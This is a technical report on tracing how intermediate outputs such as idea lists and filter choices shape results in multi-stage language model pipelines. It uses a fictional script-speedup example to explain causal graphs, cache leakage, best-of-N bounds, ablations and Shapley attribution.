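# Tracing how intermediate outputs shape the result of multi-stage language model pipelines

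## A generate-filter-implement pipeline and the model inside each stage

A language model pipeline is a chain of calls to a large language model, a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. Each call is a stage with its own prompt. An intermediate output is what a stage produces for later stages, such as a list of ideas, a plan, or a piece of code. At a hand-off, ordinary software copies an intermediate output into the prompt of the next stage, called the receiving stage. The last stage produces the result.

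There are two broad ways to find out which intermediate output made a result good or bad. An experimenter can change or remove an intermediate output, rerun the rest of the pipeline and compare the results, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Alternatively, a researcher can use interpretability methods to read and alter the numbers the model computes while it works. Researchers developed those methods mostly on single calls to a single model, so it is unclear how much they can reveal about a chain of calls.

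### The running example

Suppose a user asks a system to speed up a script that takes 90 seconds to run. The script reads a folder of sales files, turns every line into a record and prints three summaries. It parses all the files again for each summary.

Stage one receives the script and a request for ways to make it faster, and writes eight ideas: cache the parsed records, spread the files over several processor cores, replace a slow pattern-matching routine, skip columns the summaries don't use, read the files in larger blocks, write the output in one batch, move the data into a database, and switch to a faster interpreter. Stage two receives the script and the list, and keeps one idea, "cache the parsed records". Stage three receives the script and that one sentence, and writes the new code. A test program then runs the new script, checks that the summaries have not changed, and measures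 the running time, which is now 40 seconds. The example and its numbers are fictional.

Stage three receives the script but not the seven rejected ideas, so those ideas can affect the result only through stage two's choice. A capable model might detect the repeated parsing in the script even if its prompt included no idea.

Pipelines differ on that last point. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) studies a stricter kind, in which only the first stage reads the problem and each later stage reads only the previous stage's output. The paper uses the term "re-grounding" for adding the original problem back to a later stage's prompt, as the running example does with the script. *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the more general case as a directed graph in which each node is a model with a subtask, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second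 can read the first one's output. Every node can read the user's query, but from upstream it receives only the text of earlier answers that the software places in its prompt.

### Systems with this shape

Some real systems do almost the same job as the fictional one. *STARK* (2025) speeds up kernels, small programs for heavy computation on graphics processors. Its instructions tell one agent (a model with an assigned role) to give a single piece of top-priority advice, mark the block of code it concerns, and leave the advice there as a comment. Another agent then improves the marked block, so the hand-off happens inside the code file. In *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025), a model proposes ways to rearrange a program's loops. A compiler then checks whether each proposal is legal, generates the code, and sends the measured speedup or slowdown back to the model for another attempt.

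Systems that automate research have longer chains. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that takes broad research directions and produces complete machine learning papers with no human intervention during a run. Its four stages are Ideation, Planning, Experiment and Writing, and each is itself a small pipeline by the definition above. Ideation has six steps: literature review, generation of candidate directions, peer discussion and filtering, proposal drafting, a loop of review and revision, and finalisation. One agent generates the candidates and another criticises them to weed out weak ones early. A proposal moves on once it passes an automated quality check, but after repeated failures a "circuit breaker" sends the best available draft forward anyway.

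*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that divides similar work into 23 stages. Each stage has a contract that specifies its required inputs, required outputs and acceptance conditions, such as having at least two falsifiable hypotheses. The number of stages came from trial and error. An early prototype had 12, and using one call to search the literature, screen it and extract knowledge produced poor intermediate outputs whose faults compounded in later stages. With more than 30 stages, rebuilding context for each call took too much effort.

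| Running example | FARS | AutoResearchClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Stage one writes eight ideas | The Lead Agent generates candidate research directions | Three agents with opposed roles debate hypotheses (stage 8) |
| Stage two keeps one | The Peer Discussion Agent prunes candidates; a quality gate admits proposals | A synthesizer reduces the debate to two to four hypotheses (still stage 8) |
| Stage three writes the code | Planning turns the proposal into ordered steps; Experiment carries them out | Separate stages design the experiment (9) and write its code (10) |
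| A test measures the speed | Experiment records the measurements | A program runs the code, with no model call (stage 12) |

In FARS, the proposal goes to Planning, Experiment and Writing, so a single intermediate output can affect the finished paper by several routes. In AutoResearchClaw, a decision stage reads the analysed results and can send the run back to hypothesis generation, with the failure added as new evidence. The running example leaves out both the multiple routes and the loop.

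FARS also keeps its intermediate outputs. Its first public deployment ran for 417 hours and produced 166 papers, and the system stored the hypotheses, plans, code and logs behind them for anyone to inspect. An auditor can use this archive to see what each stage wrote and what came next, but the text alone often doesn't show whether a later stage relied on an earlier output.

### Inside one call

The model in each stage is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that software first splits the prompt into tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is several. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

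Each layer has two main parts. The attention part compares the current token with the tokens before it, gives each a weight, and brings in a weighted mixture of their information. A feed-forward network then reworks each token's vector separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. When stage three writes the line of code that stores the records in memory, the words "cache the parsed records" can influence that line only through attention, directly or through tokens in between.

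A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector at some token before layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is the computation that the layer performs, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

Repeating the left-hand equation for all $L$ layers gives the right-hand one, where the final vector equals the starting vector $h_0$ plus everything the layers added. This running vector is called the residual stream. Information that an early layer adds can stay in the stream for many layers, even if no later layer uses it. The vectors that the model computes at a given layer and token are called activations, and interpretability methods work on them.

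The model uses the final vector at the last token to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually by sampling from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next token. The model writes the whole program in stage three this way.

Because of the random draw, two runs with identical prompts can produce different text, and the difference can grow in a long pipeline. Liu and colleagues call research agents "stochastic and path-dependent", since one unlucky branch in hypothesis generation or code repair can decide the outcome. In one of their studies, they ran every configuration three times per topic and kept the best result. If the script in the running example is slower after someone changes the idea, tracing the cause requires checking whether the new idea or a new draw was responsible.

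The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a call can process, counting both the prompt and the output so far. The call has no access to any text outside it. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a language model as a function from a prompt to an answer that retains nothing between calls. Its parameters stay the same, so any history has to be in the next prompt. Even if one model runs all three stages of the example, stage three receives only the script and four words of advice. It has no access to anything the earlier stages computed but did not write down, including how stage one arrived at caching.

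### Four methods and what each one asks

Three of the methods that matter here need access to activations. Ablation does not, and it is the standard of comparison for the others.

- A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from a model's activations. In the running example, probing asks whether the activations in stage three, at some layer, carry the information that the chosen idea was caching and not, for instance, the use of several cores.
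- Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another run, where the two prompts differ in one chosen part, and measures how the output changes. It asks: if stage three receives "use several cores", but some of its activations come from a run with "cache the parsed records", which layers and tokens make it write a cache after all?
- Attribution scores how much each passage of the input, or each component inside the model, contributed to an output. It asks how much of the caching code stage three owes to the sentence from stage two, and how much to the script.
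- Black-box ablation removes or replaces an intermediate output, or a whole stage, and measures the change in the result. It asks how fast the final script runs if stage three receives no idea, or one of the seven that stage two rejected.

Reports on pipelines already contain ablations, but usually of whole mechanisms. Liu and colleagues removed debate, self-repair, memory of past runs and verification, mostly one at a time, and scored the resulting papers. Such a study can show that debate helps on average over ten topics, but not that a particular hypothesis shaped a particular paper. To show that, the experimenter has to change the hypothesis and hold the rest of the run fixed, and the running example needs this kind of ablation.

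### Access, use and effect

"Did the idea influence the result?" mixes together three questions that have different answers and need different evidence.

One question is whether a later stage had access to the idea. In a pipeline that passes text, you can answer this by reading the later stage's prompt, without any interpretability method. The check is worth making because an output can exist somewhere in the system without reaching the model. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) distinguishes what a tool produced from what the harness, the software around the model, delivered after trimming the text to fit a size limit. If the harness cuts idea eight from the end of a long list, stage two cannot choose it.

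A stage can also have partial access to earlier information. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes a hand-off that still mentions a required approval but calls it a formality that should not hold up the deadline. In the paper's terms, the hand-off has semantic availability because it mentions the approval, but lacks operational preservation because it no longer treats the approval as a requirement. Searching the prompt for the word "approval" would miss this change, so an access check has to examine the instructions to the receiving stage as well as the topics mentioned.

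The stage used the idea if the output it wrote depended on that sentence. High probe accuracy does not establish this, because it shows only that a property is decodable from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the information may be left over from earlier processing and unused downstream. Such leftovers are unsurprising because the residual stream is additive. In one task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), for example, a probe recovered the correct answer on about 74 percent of the trials where the model had answered wrongly. A probe can also miss information that the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), which examines image models that count objects, reports that patching some activations changed the prediction although a probe could read little from them. So neither a successful nor a failed probe for "caching"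 in stage three settles whether the sentence influenced the code.

An idea affects the result of a pipeline if the result would have been different without it, all else equal. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) makes this comparison by varying whether a receiving model has independent evidence and whether it sees a message from another model. The paper counts a case as substitution only if the receiver would have answered correctly without the message but switches to the message's specific wrong answer after seeing it. This is an effect on the receiving stage's answer, and in a longer pipeline it may not carry through to the final result.

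The running example shows the difference between access, use and effect. Stage three may have access to "cache the parsed records" but ignore it and write code for several cores. It may also follow the sentence closely but produce the same program it would have written from the script alone, in which case it used the idea and the idea had no effect. Ablation alone would not distinguish these two cases if the script were equally fast with and without the idea. Telling them apart is the most plausible use for methods that look inside the model.

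The rejected ideas can affect the result even though stage three had no access to them. If stage two preferred caching only because the seven alternatives looked weak beside it, a different list would have led to a different choice and different code. Examining stage three's activations would not reveal this influence.

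## What passes from one stage to the next

The rejected ideas in the running example can change the code without appearing in stage three's prompt. A causal graph shows such routes explicitly. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects.

### The running example as a graph

The graph has five nodes: the task (the script and the request to speed it up), the ideas, the choice, the code, and the result. The task has an arrow to each of the others, because every stage receives the script, and the test program compares the new summaries with the old ones. The remaining arrows run from ideas to choice, from choice to code, and from code to result, with none from ideas to code.

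*Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) treats chained model calls as a graph. Each node is a random variable whose value is a piece of text, and a language model supplies the probability of that text given the text at the nodes with arrows into it. In one of the paper's experiments, two roles, Alice and Bob, play Twenty Questions. If Alice's answer contains the secret word, software replaces the word with "concept" before Bob receives the answer. A graph of a real pipeline therefore has to record the text that was received, which may differ from the text that was sent.

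The graph leaves out activations, which sit inside each stage between the prompt and the output.

### Why earlier activations add nothing once the text is known

Suppose that stages exchange only text. Let $t$ be the task, $a$ all the activations that stage one computes, $i$ the ideas, $c$ the choice, $k$ the code and $r$ the result. The probability of a complete run is

$$p(a,i,c,k,r \mid t) = p(a,i \mid t)\; p(c \mid t,i)\; p(k \mid t,c)\; p(r \mid t,k).$$

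The activations appear only in the first factor, because stage two's prompt contains the script and the list and nothing else from stage one. Dividing by that factor and adding up over all possible choices and programs gives

$$p(r \mid t,a,i) = \sum_{c,k} p(c \mid t,i)\; p(k \mid t,c)\; p(r \mid t,k) = p(r \mid t,i).$$

Someone who knows the task and the list cannot predict the running time any better by also reading stage one's activations. Likewise, if they know the task and the chosen sentence, neither the list nor any activation from the first two stages improves the prediction. In statistical terms, the text screens off the earlier activations from the result.

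The task must be among the known quantities because stage three receives the script directly. In the pipeline in *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026), by contrast, a Collector writes a neutral report on a text, an Evaluator assesses the report, and a Decider assigns a label from the assessment alone. Given the assessment alone, the label is therefore independent of everything earlier, including the original text. The experimenters save the input, both intermediate outputs and the label for every example so they can look for the stage where information was lost.

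Stage one's activations are still relevant despite screening off. They helped to produce the list, and partway through the call they may predict which ideas will appear on it. A property may also be easier to read from activations with a probe than from the finished text, even if both contain it. The equation describes an ideal predictor who knows every conditional probability, which no researcher does.

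It also assumes that the random draws in different stages are independent and that the model is known. If the software uses the same random seed for every call, or the provider sometimes switches model versions, stage one's activations can contain information about a random draw or model version that also affects stage three.

A related theorem, the data processing inequality, limits what a message can contain. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies it to a correct answer $Y$, a full context $C$, and a message $M$ that a model writes from that context:

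$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other. The paper concludes that a single model with the full context can do at least as well as a chain that passes on only the message. This assumes the best possible use of the context, and real models often fall short of that. In the synthetic tasks of *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), models sometimes had difficulty using complete messages. So if stage three writes slow code, the sentence may have left out something that stage one's activations contained, or stage three may have failed to use what the sentence did contain. Stage three's activations can provide evidence of that failure, but they cannot reveal what stage one left out.

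### Files, memory, tools and caches

The equation fails if a later stage receives anything from stage one besides the list. In the simplest case, stage one might save a shared file, such as a timing log, that stage three later opens. Memory that persists between runs has a similar effect, because notes from an earlier run can influence several stages of the current one. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* switches off persistence in its experiments to keep the runs independent.

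Tools can also carry influence that appears in no prompt. Suppose stage one runs the script to see where it spends its time. The operating system may then keep the sales files in memory, in which case the final test reads them faster regardless of what the new code does. For files, memory and tools alike, adding the missing item to the graph as a node makes the equation hold again, though more quantities must then be known.

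Reused caches are harder to deal with. As a transformer reads text, it computes two vectors, a key and a value, for each token at each layer, and later tokens use them in attention. Serving software often stores these vectors and reuses them when a new prompt begins with the same text. This is called prefix caching, and it is harmless here because the new call would have computed the same vectors.

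In *Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography*, Bai and Eisner (2025) go further by letting any call reuse the stored vectors of any earlier message. In their tests, the first token of a reply arrived 2.0 to 6.2 times sooner. But the vectors for a message depend on everything the model had read when it wrote that message. Stage two wrote "cache the parsed records" after reading all eight ideas. If stage three reuses stage two's vectors for those four words, the vectors can carry information about the seven rejected ideas, even though stage three's prompt text contains none of them. Bai and Eisner call this information leakage.

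Adding the stored vectors to the known quantities would make the equation hold, but activations would then count as part of the hand-off, as they do in pipelines that deliberately pass hidden states. An auditor would not notice the leak from reading the prompts, so any attempt at tracing should begin by checking how the serving software reuses its caches.

### Hand-offs in The AI Scientist

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. Reviewers at a machine learning workshop gave one of its papers an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The version that produced this paper doesn't need a human to provide starting code. Its main hand-offs between stages take three forms.

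- The idea reaches the experiments as a structured text file with named fields, including a short hypothesis, related work, an abstract, planned experiments and risk factors.
- The experiments run in four stages, and each one searches through many versions of the code. A model acting as judge picks the best version, and the next stage starts from it.
- A model call condenses the experimental journal into a summary of key results and observations, and the paper-writing stage receives this summary.

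The call that condenses the journal is also a stage under this report's definition. A wrong claim in the finished paper may come from the experiment, the summary or the writing.

Earlier stages also affect later ones by routes that bypass these texts. The script that draws the final figures loads numerical results from files, so a figure can show something that the summary leaves out. Right after ideation, a model defines the metrics used to judge whether new code beats the baseline, and the software moves from the second experimental stage to the third only when the new code beats it. An early output can therefore determine, through the software that controls the run, when a later stage begins and which code it starts from. The graph needs an arrow for each of these routes.

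The system also uses different models for different jobs. OpenAI's o3 generates ideas and criticises code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, GPT-4o examines plots and guides the search, and o4-mini handles reviewing. Yamada and colleagues chose these models through small pilot runs and designed the system so that other models can replace them. The models' developers do not publish the weights, so outside researchers cannot study activations at any stage. Even with full access, researchers would have no reason to expect a direction in o3's residual stream to mean the same thing in Claude Sonnet 4's, and the two streams may not have the same number of dimensions.

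### Tracing in two halves

In a text-only pipeline, later stages receive the text an earlier stage wrote but not the activations that produced it, so tracing an idea splits into two investigations. The first covers how stage one came to write "cache the parsed records" in its list, and the second covers what later stages did with that sentence. The second would proceed in the same way if a person had typed the list, because stage three's computation depends on the words in its prompt and not on their origin. Researchers can therefore write replacement ideas by hand for experiments.

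The split affects gradients, which many attribution methods use. A gradient measures how much an output changes per small change in some quantity, such as an activation. To sample a token, software can draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, then add up the probabilities of the tokens in the vocabulary until the total passes $u$. With $u$ fixed, a tiny change to an activation shifts the probabilities slightly but usually doesn't change the selected token. The derivative of the selected token is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined where the token switches, so a gradient cannot pass from the running time back through the sampled list into stage one.

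It is still possible to compute the gradient of the average result. Let $\theta$ be a quantity inside stage one, such as an amount that a researcher adds to one activation. Since $\theta$ affects only the probabilities of the lists,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[r \mid t,i]\; \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(i \mid t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(i \mid t)\,\big].$$

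Estimating the right-hand side requires many complete runs, and everything after the list remains a black box. The estimate is also an average over lists, so it does not show how a particular list led to a particular program. Shared caches are also an exception here. Bai and Eisner train their model by running gradients back through every step of a workflow. This works because the stored vectors connect the calls and recorded runs keep the text fixed.

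Sampling also discards the alternatives that a stage nearly wrote. *Beyond tokens* (2026) reports that one token can convey at most about 15 to 17 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size, while the vector it came from has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. The comparison overstates the loss, because most of that raw capacity is unlikely to hold usable information and a message has many tokens. Within a call, later tokens can also use the earlier vectors through attention.

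Stage one may have given "store the daily totals in a file" almost the same probability as an idea that made the list, but after the hand-off, stage two cannot find that out. Software can save the token probabilities if the model provider returns them, but they cover only the alternatives at each step of the text that the model wrote.

### What a filter can convey

Stage two copies its output, the caching idea, from the list of eight ideas in its input. The only information it adds is that it chose caching. To someone who already has the list, the choice conveys at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If stage two chooses caching in nine out of ten runs on this list and spreads its other choices evenly over the remaining seven ideas, the choice conveys about 0.75 bits on average.

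The limit is higher if the filter may keep any subset of the eight, because it then has 256 possible outputs and can convey up to 8 bits. If it also rewrites an idea or adds a reason, it is writing text as well as selecting it, and the limit no longer applies.

Three bits can still make a large difference to the result, since one idea may halve the running time and another may do nothing. The bound limits how much information about the process behind the choice reaches the later stages, or an auditor reading their prompts. Many different internal processes would lead to the same pick, so a single run gives very little evidence of which one occurred. Studying the filter therefore requires its activations or many runs on varied lists.

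A different quantity describes how far filtering shifts the kind of idea that gets through. Suppose stage one runs $N$ times independently with the same prompt and writes one idea each time, and the filter keeps the idea with the highest score. This is called best-of-$N$ selection. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that a single run produces idea $y$, and $\pi_N(y)$ the probability that $y$ is the idea kept. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them satisfies

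$$D(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_N(y) \ln \frac{\pi_N(y)}{\pi(y)} \;\leq\; \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For $N = 8$ the bound is $2.079 - 0.875 \approx 1.20$ nats, or about 1.74 bits (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms).

The formula comes from looking at ranks. Let $u$ be the fraction of single draws that score below a given idea. For one draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 if scores are continuous. For the best of $N$ draws, its density is $N u^{N-1}$, and the divergence between the two is

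$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Mapping ranks back to ideas can merge cases but cannot separate them, so by the data processing inequality the divergence cannot increase.

The formula is only an upper bound, though earlier papers often treated it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved this, assuming independent draws, a finite number of possible outputs and no tied scores. In its counterexample, which has two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, while the formula grows without limit as $N$ increases. The paper also showed that if no output has probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. With eight draws and no output more likely than one in a thousand, the error is at most 0.112 nats. *Information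 Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) used the data processing inequality to prove the bound under a weaker condition, allowing ties and infinitely many outputs, and identified when the bound holds with equality.

The figure of 1.20 nats does not apply to the running example, because the example doesn't meet the assumptions behind that figure. Stage one writes its eight ideas in one list, so each idea depends on those above it. Ideas in The AI Scientist also depend on earlier ones, because its prompt shows the model the ideas it has already generated and asks for a new one. Stage two may also judge ideas against each other, whereas best-of-$N$ requires that each idea's score not depend on the other ideas. The limit of 3 bits still applies, since it depends only on the number of options.

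### Why the rejected ideas matter

If a record contains only "cache the parsed records", almost any filter could have produced that output. Stage two may have picked the most promising idea, the first one on the list or the shortest. A researcher needs the full list to rerun the choice, change the order or replace one of the rejected ideas.

The rejected ideas are also needed to judge how well the filter works. If the pipeline implements only the selected ideas, nobody learns how fast the rejected ones would have made the script. In the experimental part of Yamada and colleagues' system, the journal stores the code, results, error messages and judge's evaluation for each version in the search, including those the judge passed over. However, versions that the search abandoned early have no final result to compare.

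### Scores before and after execution

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well scores for research ideas predict the results of carrying them out. They took ideas on language model prompting from an earlier study in which experts had scored the written proposals. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24 of the ideas, and human researchers had written 19. Each of 43 researchers then received a random idea within a topic they chose, spent an average of 103 hours on it, and wrote a short paper. They could adjust experimental details but not the core method. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

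The table gives the average scores on a scale of 1 to 10 and the correlation between an idea's scores before and after execution.

| Measure | AI ideas: before → after | Correlation | Human ideas: before → after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | −0.02 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | −0.32 | 4.40 → 4.48 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.17 | 4.83 → 4.78 | 0.02 |
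| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | −0.09 | 4.60 → 3.97 | 0.16 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas scored higher as proposals but lower as finished projects, though the final difference was not statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. Changes during execution explain little of the drop. The main change was that the researchers replaced the human evaluations proposed in six AI ideas with automatic ones, and leaving out those six ideas did not alter the conclusions. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that a method would work, whereas reviewers of the finished projects could see whether it had.

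For a filter, the correlations matter more than the averages. If every idea lost two points, the ranking would stay the same and the filter would still pick the right one. Correlations near zero suggest that the early ranking was of little use, but the samples are too small to establish this. For the overall score of the AI ideas, a rough 95 percent interval runs from −0.48 to 0.32, so a modest positive relationship is still possible. Disagreement between reviewers would also push the correlations towards zero.

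Unlike a pipeline, the study relied on people to score and implement the ideas. Its ideas also came from seven topics, while stage two compares ideas for a single script. Testing whether an idea speeds up a script takes minutes and gives a measurable result. If such a pipeline stored its rejected ideas, it could implement all eight ideas and compare stage two's choice with the measured times.

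## Measuring influence by changing intermediate outputs

A pipeline that implements all eight ideas and times the resulting scripts already performs a black-box ablation, because it varies the idea passed to stage three and compares the results. The choice of replacement for the original output determines what such a comparison measures.

### Deletion, replacement, editing and resampling

| Change in the running example | Question it answers |
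|---|---|
| Stage three receives the script and no idea | Does the pipeline do better with an idea than without one? |
| Stage three receives "make the script faster" | Does the content of the idea matter, or would any sentence in that position do? |
| Stage three receives one of the eight ideas at random | Does stage two choose better than chance? |
| "Cache the parsed records" becomes "cache the parsed records on disk" | Does this detail carry over into the code? |
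| Stage one or stage two runs again with the same prompt | How much does the result depend on which text the stage happened to write? |

Deletion is the simplest change, but it is hard to interpret in the middle of a chain. Without the list, stage two has nothing to choose from, and the run may fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of the ideas. *SkillShapley* (2026), which scores the steps in the written procedures that agents follow, warns that in assembly-line workflows, a large score for a middle step may mean only that the chain fails without something in that position. An experimenter who deletes stage two must also decide what stage three gets. Passing on the whole list lets stage three do its own filtering, which is a different experiment from passing on a random idea.

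An edit is most informative when the experimenter can predict its consequence. If the edited sentence contains "on disk", the new program should write a file, and anyone can check that in the code without timing it. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) applied this idea to the written reasoning of one model, Qwen3-4B, as it solved lookup puzzles about made-up names in two to six steps. The researchers changed the name the model had stated at one step, cut everything after it, and let the model continue. Each changed name implied one particular wrong answer, and the model gave that answer in 88.2 percent of 873 cases. Other wrong answers did not count, so the test distinguishes following the edit from making some other error because of it.

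When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane altered the model's activations at the same step without changing the text, the figure was 76.9 percent. They conclude that text edits overstate how much the model's computation relies on what it wrote. In a text-only pipeline, stages pass only text to each other, so editing the text measures the effect that matters.

Resampling limits the replacements to outputs the stage would produce. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used it on single reasoning traces, generating 100 continuations at each sentence to see how the outcomes shifted. In a pipeline, the experimenter can rerun stage two on the same list, or stage one on the same script, then run the later stages on each new output.

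The experimenter also has to decide what to hold fixed. If the list changes and both later stages rerun, the measured effect includes any change in stage two's choice. If the list changes but the software still passes "cache the parsed records" to stage three, the code in a text-only pipeline should vary no more than it does between ordinary reruns. This is an easy test for leaks, because a larger difference would point to a hidden route, such as a shared file or a reused cache.

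### A two-by-two experiment

Suppose a run succeeds if the new script produces the right summaries in under 45 seconds, half the original time. An experimenter wants to know how much stage one's ideas and stage two's filtering each contribute to the success rate. The experimenter can replace the ideas with the same eight general suggestions for every script, and can replace the filter with a random choice. The success rates below are invented.

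| | Filter chooses | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Generated ideas | 60% | 48% |
| Stock ideas | 46% | 44% |

Generated ideas add 14 points when the filter chooses ($60-46$) and 4 points when the choice is random ($48-44$). The filter adds 12 points with generated ideas and 2 points with stock ideas. The interaction is the amount by which one component's effect depends on the other:

$$(60-46)-(48-44) = 60-48-46+44 = 10 \text{ points}.$$

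One possible explanation is that the generated list contains a few very good ideas that a random choice usually misses, while the stock ideas are all about equally useful.

In an ablation that removes one component at a time, removing the ideas would lower the score by 14 points and removing the filter would lower it by 12. These drops add up to 26 points, but the full pipeline scores only 16 points higher than the version with neither component. The sum counts the 10-point interaction twice, because removing either component loses it.

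Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, divide the 16 points without double counting. Let $v(S)$ be the success rate when the components in set $S$ are present. With $n$ components in the full set $N$, component $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

This is the average gain from adding component $i$, over all the orders in which one could add the components. With two components there are two orders, each with weight one half:

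$$\phi_{\text{ideas}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(4+14) = 9, \qquad \phi_{\text{filter}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(2+12) = 7.$$

The shares sum to 16, with the interaction split equally between them by convention. Someone deciding whether to pay for the filter needs the 12-point figure, since that is how much the working pipeline would lose without the filter. The shares also depend on the replacements, so a better stock list would reduce the ideas' share.

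*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tests five components of an agent in all 32 on/off combinations: planning instructions, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The tests used Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. On a score from 0 to 1, tool use had a Shapley value of 0.177. Planning had a value of −0.029 (95 percent interval from −0.055 to −0.003), so adding it lowered the score on average. The effects also depended on the model. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the score by 0.072 with the 8-billion-parameter model and raised it by 0.072 with the 70-billion-parameter version.

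The number of combinations doubles with every added component, so testing them all soon takes too many runs. This approach also works best when each component has a sensible substitute. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) tests all combinations of default modules and test variants, so every position in the workflow stays filled.

### Sampling error and the AutoMIP ablation

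With 100 independent runs in each cell, the standard error of the 14-point effect is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{100} + \frac{0.46 \times 0.54}{100}} \approx 0.070,$$

or about 7 points. A 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0 to 28 points, so after 200 runs the experimenter can barely tell whether the ideas help. The interaction combines all four cells and has a standard error of about 10 points, as large as the interaction itself. An 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level would take about 770 runs per cell.

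Better design can reduce the number of runs needed. Using the same tasks in every cell removes much of the variation from differences in task difficulty. If all eight ideas on a list are implemented, the average of their results is the expected result of a random choice, and the filter's result is that of the idea it picked. Reusing a single list for all 100 runs would be a mistake, though, because the standard error would then apply only to that list, not to the lists stage one usually writes.

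Liu's experiment shows how unstable single runs can be. In the first sweep of 100 questions, the combination of planning, tools, reasoning and reflection scored 0.254, the third-highest score among combinations with tools. Its average over ten random seeds was 0.170, the lowest of the eleven ten-seed averages Liu lists. Only 16 of the 32 combinations had repeated seeds, so the Shapley values, though calculated exactly, are based on scores that are partly noise.

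Ablations of research systems often have far fewer runs. *Autoresearch in Mixed-Integer Linear and Nonlinear Programming* (Gu, Wu et al., 2026) presents AutoMIP, which guides a coding agent through hard optimisation problems. AutoMIP keeps five to ten research directions and picks an unused one at random when the current direction stalls. It also keeps a tree of earlier experiments so that the agent can restart from any suitable one. On 20 problems, each with a twelve-hour limit, success meant beating the best known solution, or finding a first valid one where none existed.

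| Version | Problems solved | Difference from full version | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AutoMIP | 15 of 20 | | |
| Without the pool | 12 of 20 | 15 points | −14 to 44 |
| Without the tree | 10 of 20 | 25 points | −4 to 54 |

The intervals use the same rough formula as above and treat the groups as independent. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives p-values of about 0.50 and 0.19. All three versions attempted the same problems, so a paired test is more appropriate, but even the most favourable pairing would not give a p-value below 0.05. If the full version solved every problem that the version without the tree solved, plus five more, the two-sided p-value would be 0.0625. The equivalent best case for the pool comparison gives 0.25. An unpaired comparison would need about 150 problems per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting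 a true difference between 75 and 60 percent.

Gu and colleagues also report that the full version was faster and used fewer tokens. These figures are not independent evidence in its favor, because an unsolved problem uses the full twelve hours.

The design also limits the conclusions. The version without the pool still generates a new direction whenever it needs one, so the comparison tests the value of storing alternatives in advance, not the value of having ideas at all. Gu and colleagues call the two components complementary, but their ablation doesn't include a version with both removed, which is needed to calculate the interaction.

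### How much of the variation an idea explains

Differences between cells measure the effect of particular substitutions. A separate question is how much of the ordinary run-to-run variation comes from an intermediate output. For a fixed task, let $Y$ be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $M$ be the idea that stage two passes on. The law of total variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid M]).$$

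The first term on the right is the variation from the later random draws when the idea stays the same. The second is the variation in success rates between ideas.

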